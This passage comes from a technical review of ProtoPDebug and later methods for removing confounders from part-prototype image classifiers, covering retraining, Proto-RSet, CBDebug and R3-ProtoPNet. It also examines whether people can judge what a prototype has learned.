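F1 on the test images rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The paper does not state how it averages F1 over the two classes in this experiment, but macro F1, which it uses for the coloured squares, fits the numbers well. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, which is enough to work out what some trivial ways of labelling them would score:

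| Labelling rule | F1, positive | F1, negative | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every image positive | 0.51 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Call every image negative | 0 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Toss a coin | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The uncorrected ProtoPNet has the same score as a rule that labels every image positive, and the authors report that it did label too many images positive. Such a network would have scored around 0.5 if the paper's figure were the F1 of the positive class. If the figure is macro F1, the uncorrected network had learned nothing that carried over to new hospitals, and the corrected one was slightly better than a coin flip. Much of the improvement from 0.26 to 0.54 would then come from no longer labeling nearly every image positive.

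That is still progress, since the corrected part-prototypes no longer showed confounders. But it is far from a usable diagnostic tool, and the authors call the evaluation preliminary. A difference between two collections also may not be confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's machine produces slightly darker images, the clue is spread across the whole X-ray, and there is no patch for a person to cut out and forbid.

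In this experiment, the authors also ran the paper's only test of the remembering loss, repeating the last two rounds with its weight set to zero. F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in the third round and from 0.54 to 0.40 in the fourth. A network that called every image negative would also score 0.40, so this one may have gone to that opposite extreme, though other errors could produce the same score.

This effect is surprisingly large, because the remembering term cannot change the training loss by as much as 0.2. Its weight is 0.01, and activations could not exceed about 18 even with the tiny constant that the forgetting loss uses. The paper reports no repeated runs of either version, and results could easily vary between runs with only 250 positive images in the training set. In these runs, the remembering loss prevented a decline between the third and fourth rounds but did not produce any further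 improvement.

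## Later tests of the method and its assumptions

### Changing the weights instead of retraining

Donnelly and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug against their own method, Proto-RSet, which they presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025. They object that retraining is slow and not guaranteed to work. Proto-RSet changes only the final weights and leaves the convolutional layers and part-prototypes as they are.

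With everything else fixed, the training loss has a single lowest point, at some set of weights w*. Near that point the loss is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Donnelly and colleagues accept any weights whose loss is at most a little above the minimum, usually 10%. Such a collection of nearly equally good models is called a Rashomon set, and under this approximation it has the shape of an ellipsoid.

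If a user rejects part-prototype j, the software requires wⱼ = 0, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Every point in the slice represents a network that doesn't use part-prototype j but fits the training images about as well as before. The slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can reject another part-prototype in the same way. If the slice is empty, every near-optimal network uses part-prototype j, and the software warns the user.

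The other weights adjust to compensate. In one example, removing a part-prototype for the Least Auklet raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0. To keep the calculation manageable, each part-prototype can count only towards its own class, which makes H 40,000 times smaller for a task with 200 classes.

To compare ProtoPDebug with two simpler methods, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The validation photographs had no squares. Lay users recruited online removed every part-prototype they thought focused entirely on a square. The researchers then gave each user's rejections to all three methods. One of the simpler methods set the weights of the rejected part-prototypes to zero, and the other also refitted the final weights with a penalty on those of the rejected part-prototypes.

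| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in validation accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights penalised and refitted | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

These times exclude the time people spent looking at images. Users of Proto-RSet needed 33.6 minutes on average in total. With ProtoPDebug, the same inspection plus one training run would take about two hours, so Proto-RSet's advantage in total time is closer to fourfold than fiftyfold. Its users still benefit from seeing the effect of each rejection within seconds.

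The average changes in accuracy don't show which method is better, because with 31 users the average for ProtoPDebug has a standard error of almost two points. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The spread matters more than the averages, since ProtoPDebug made some networks much less accurate and others much more accurate, while Proto-RSet hardly changed the accuracy of any. This fits how the methods work, since a network retrained with ProtoPDebug can learn new features or lose old ones, while Proto-RSet can only reuse what the network already has.

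Donnelly and colleagues also looked for confounders that survived correction. They used the feedback of one user who had found all the clearly confounded part-prototypes, and counted the part-prototypes in each corrected network that still focused mostly on a square. ProtoPDebug left 21, or 6.3% of the part-prototypes in use, and Proto-RSet left 7, or 0.5%. The percentages exaggerate this threefold difference because the ProtoPDebug network used fewer part-prototypes, about 330 against roughly 1,400, judging by the percentages. The user had not marked the seven that remained in Proto-RSet. Marking them would have removed them, whereas ProtoPDebug does not guarantee that marking a part-prototype will remove it.

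### How fair the comparison was

The researchers ran only one round of correction with ProtoPDebug. They describe this as generous, which is true of computing time, since they counted only one training run. But Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method for repeated rounds, and in their own bird experiment the second round removed background patches that the first had left. More rounds might have removed some of the 21 that remained in the later test, and each would have taken about an hour and a half.

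The feedback was also less precise than it appears. Users removed 80.8 part-prototypes on average, but Donnelly and colleagues counted only 27 of 1,509 as clearly confounded. They counted a part-prototype only if its highlighted box lay entirely on a square, so some of the other removed part-prototypes may have partly covered one, while others may have shown real parts of birds.

Mistaken rejections probably hurt ProtoPDebug more than Proto-RSet. If a user rejects a good part-prototype of a wing, Proto-RSet drops that one and can shift its weight to a similar one, whereas ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss pushes every part-prototype of the class away from the wing. In a separate test on birds, cars and dogs, the researchers removed up to 100 part-prototypes at random, most of which were presumably sound. ProtoPDebug lost accuracy as more were removed, and Proto-RSet did not.

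These users were also the more careful ones. Of the 51 people who finished the task, the researchers excluded 20, either for finding fewer than 10% of the clearly confounded part-prototypes or for removing more than two that came from photographs without a square. This 39% failure rate is a concern for anyone who plans to collect such feedback from the public, because coloured squares are about as obvious as confounders get. The lay judges in the ProtoPDebug study did much better, but they answered one simple question about each patch instead of searching through 1,509 part-prototypes.

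The test also suited Proto-RSet because most species had many sound part-prototypes to rely on, whereas the networks of Bontempelli and colleagues had only two part-prototypes per species.

Removing a part-prototype can reduce accuracy when there is no good substitute, as a medical example shows. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that ten of its 21 part-prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another part-prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It did not allow the removal of the tenth, which seemed to be confounded. When the researchers removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

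They then added 25 new part-prototypes, drawn at random from parts of the training images. Nine of these showed mostly background, so they removed those nine and all ten of the original targets. The resulting network had 27 part-prototypes and was as accurate as the original. The network had needed the confounder only because it had nothing to replace it with. ProtoPDebug addresses this problem by retraining. Random sampling worked here, but it can only choose among features that the convolutional layers already provide. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a confounder could have helped on both, and these accuracies don't show how the network would perform in another clinic.

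### Turning rejected concepts into image weights

Enouen and Galhotra also retrain the network, but they change the training data instead of penalising the part-prototypes. In their method, CBDebug, a person first rejects some concepts, such as bamboo or water behind a bird. The software then records how strongly each rejected concept activates on every training image and uses these scores as labels for the background, so nobody has to annotate the images one by one.

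The next step gives more weight to images that break the misleading pattern. The software pairs each image's scores with its class label, then makes a second version of the list in which it has shuffled the labels. Shuffling destroys any link between background and class. A small classifier learns to tell the two lists apart, and if η is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled list, the image gets the weight

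u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird in front of water is typical of the real list, so η is low and its weight is below 1. A waterbird in front of bamboo is rare in the real list but common in the shuffled one, so its weight is high.

Enouen and Galhotra give the average weights for one user's feedback on Waterbirds, the 4,795 training photographs for their task of telling waterbirds from landbirds:

| Bird and background | Photographs | Average weight |
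|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Before weighting, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds in front of water and 2% of those in front of land. With the weights, these shares become about 54% and 9%. The background is then a much weaker clue to the type of bird, but it still helps somewhat.

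Very large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also pastes patches of rejected concepts into some images, mostly those with low weights, and keeps their labels. For example, it might add a patch of bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water. CBDebug then trains the network further on the altered and weighted images.

The main measure is again worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the network handles worst. A network that relies on the background can have a high average accuracy because most images follow the usual pattern, but it does badly on waterbirds over land. Six computer science students gave the feedback. Besides Waterbirds, the tests used MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading clue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra also tried Learning from Failure,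 an existing method that reweights images without human feedback.

| Method, applied to PIP-Net | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 ± 2.7% | 52.4 ± 2.0% |
| Removal of rejected concepts | 74.4 ± 2.2% | 55.0 ± 2.6% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9% | 52.4 ± 1.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4 ± 0.8% | 56.0 ± 1.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3% | 57.3 ± 3.1% |

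ProtoPDebug made no difference on either Waterbirds or MetaShift. Deleting the concepts worked slightly better, as did the method that used no feedback. CBDebug clearly beat ProtoPDebug on Waterbirds, by 7.8 points. On MetaShift it led ProtoPDebug by 4.9 points, but its lead over Learning from Failure was too small to conclude much from.

This is a poor result for ProtoPDebug, but the version that Enouen and Galhotra tested differs from the original. PIP-Net has no part-prototype vectors, so they could not measure the distance between a prototype and a forbidden cut-out. They instead penalised the network for activating rejected concepts on stored patches. They also retrained the convolutional layers, which Bontempelli and colleagues had frozen.

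The design of PIP-Net may also have made the penalty less effective. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) explains that PIP-Net uses a softmax to assign each image patch to one concept. If a penalty lowers the score of the rejected concept on a patch of bamboo, the scores of other concepts must rise, and one of them can become the new bamboo detector. ProtoPDebug again had only one round, and repeated rounds might have caught the new detector.

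CBDebug's reweighting step needs images that break the pattern, and Waterbirds has 240. The blue-square example has none, so only the pasting step could help, by putting squares on other birds.

Its feedback also applies to the whole task. This does no harm when the background is irrelevant to every label, but a person cannot forbid a concept for one class and keep it for another, as they can with ProtoPDebug. Enouen and Galhotra name this as a limitation.

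### Ratings and manual switches

Two earlier variants collect simpler feedback. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3-ProtoPNet. The researchers asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a part-prototype's activation covered the bird. They used 500 ratings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two activations people would prefer. Its predictions were correct for 90% of held-out pairs. The software then moves poorly rated part-prototypes towards image parts with better predicted ratings, replaces the worst ones and retrains the part-prototype network.

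Average activation precision rose from 73% to 87%, and accuracy improved in five of the six networks. In one network, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% after the part-prototypes changed, then recovered to 79.6% with retraining. People don't have to inspect the network again after each change, because the reward model does this instead. The comparison was with plain ProtoPNets, so it doesn't show whether ratings work better than ProtoPDebug's cut-outs.

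PIP-Net allows an even simpler correction, which Nauta and colleagues studied on medical images in 2023. Its final weights cannot be negative, so a concept can only add evidence for a class. Setting the concept's weights to zero removes that evidence, which is the removal step in the table above.

### Whether people can see what a part-prototype encodes

All of these methods depend on a person recognising, from a highlighted patch, what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues had reason to think people could do this. They wrote that the image parts closest to a part-prototype in their ProtoPNet generally share one concept. For example, the parts closest to one part-prototype were all heads of Black-footed Albatrosses, and those closest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of Golden-winged Warblers.

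Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, questioned whether images that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. In one experiment, they changed the pixels of bird photographs by amounts too small for people to notice. A part-prototype that had correctly matched a bird's head now matched its belly even more strongly, although the network still gave the right label. The researchers constructed these changes deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how the network treats ordinary photographs.

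Their other experiment is more relevant to debugging. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. They then showed the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the activations were much lower without compression, and accuracy also fell. The network had partly learned to recognise compression artefacts, even though its attribution maps highlighted parts of the bird.

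A person using ProtoPDebug would see a bird's head in such a map and leave the part-prototype alone. If they marked the cut-out as valid, the remembering loss could even strengthen the confounder, because the stored vector would represent both the artefacts and the head. Adding more judges would not help, since they would all see the same head.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two measurements, consistency and stability, to test a related doubt. For each test image of a class, they draw a box around the point where a part-prototype activates most and check which labelled body parts fall inside it. A part-prototype is consistent if the same body part appears in a large enough share of the boxes. With a threshold of 80%, for instance, a part-prototype whose box covers the beak in 25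 of 30 images would pass. Stability is the share of images in which the box covers the same body parts after the researchers add noise to them.

They concluded that existing networks were not interpretable enough. One cause is that the deep layers of a network mix information from different places, so a cell in the grid may describe more than the patch beneath it. Another is that neighbouring species can share a feature. A part-prototype for the wing of a Chipping Sparrow must not respond to the almost identical wing of a Field Sparrow, so it can't simply detect a wing.

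Newer evidence supports this. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool (a variant that shares part-prototypes between classes) and PIP-Net. They could often guess from one image what a part-prototype stood for, but the guess failed when they compared it with the closest training image. They also report low consistency scores for all three networks, but these are harder to interpret because the formula averages over body parts. If the average includes parts that a part-prototype never covers, even one that always landed on the beak alone would score low. Their networks were also less accurate than the originals, so better-trained ones might do better.

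Other researchers have tried to deal with mixed part-prototypes instead of only measuring them. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which 54 participants looked at part-prototypes that the software had picked out as likely to be inconsistent. When they agreed that a part-prototype was inconsistent, they sorted its image patches into two concepts or "something else" so that the software could split it in two. ProtoPDebug doesn't have this option. A person can reject the sky patches and keep the wing patches, but retraining may not separate them.

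*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into the network. The model assigns each image patch to exactly one of 1,024 concepts and stores differences in appearance, such as the type of a wheel, in a separate code. Its concepts were more consistent across images than those of a model that relies on language, and a user study supported this. Consistent concepts are easier to name, but a concept that appears on every wheel could still carry information that people cannot see in the patch.

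Researchers are still developing methods that let people correct a model by looking at examples. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, a 2026 paper, attaches example image parts to concepts with names such as "grey hair" so that people can check what each concept represents in the model and remove misleading examples. A person can spot an irrelevant background this way, but would miss JPEG artefacts here too.

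The 96% agreement among ProtoPDebug's lay judges therefore shows only that people saw the same thing in a patch; the network may have used something else. A "background" verdict is safer than a "bird" verdict, because a part-prototype that repeatedly activates on empty sky is suspect whatever it has learned there. A "bird" verdict rules out only confounders that are visible and lie elsewhere in the picture. The judges also had no source image that exactly matched the part-prototype, because projection was disabled in the experiments.

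Changing an image and measuring the activation again gives a more direct answer. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with compression, and in 2021 Nauta and colleagues developed a tool that shows how much a part-prototype depends on particular image attributes. This check could run before a person marks a cut-out as valid, but someone would first have to think of the attribute to test.
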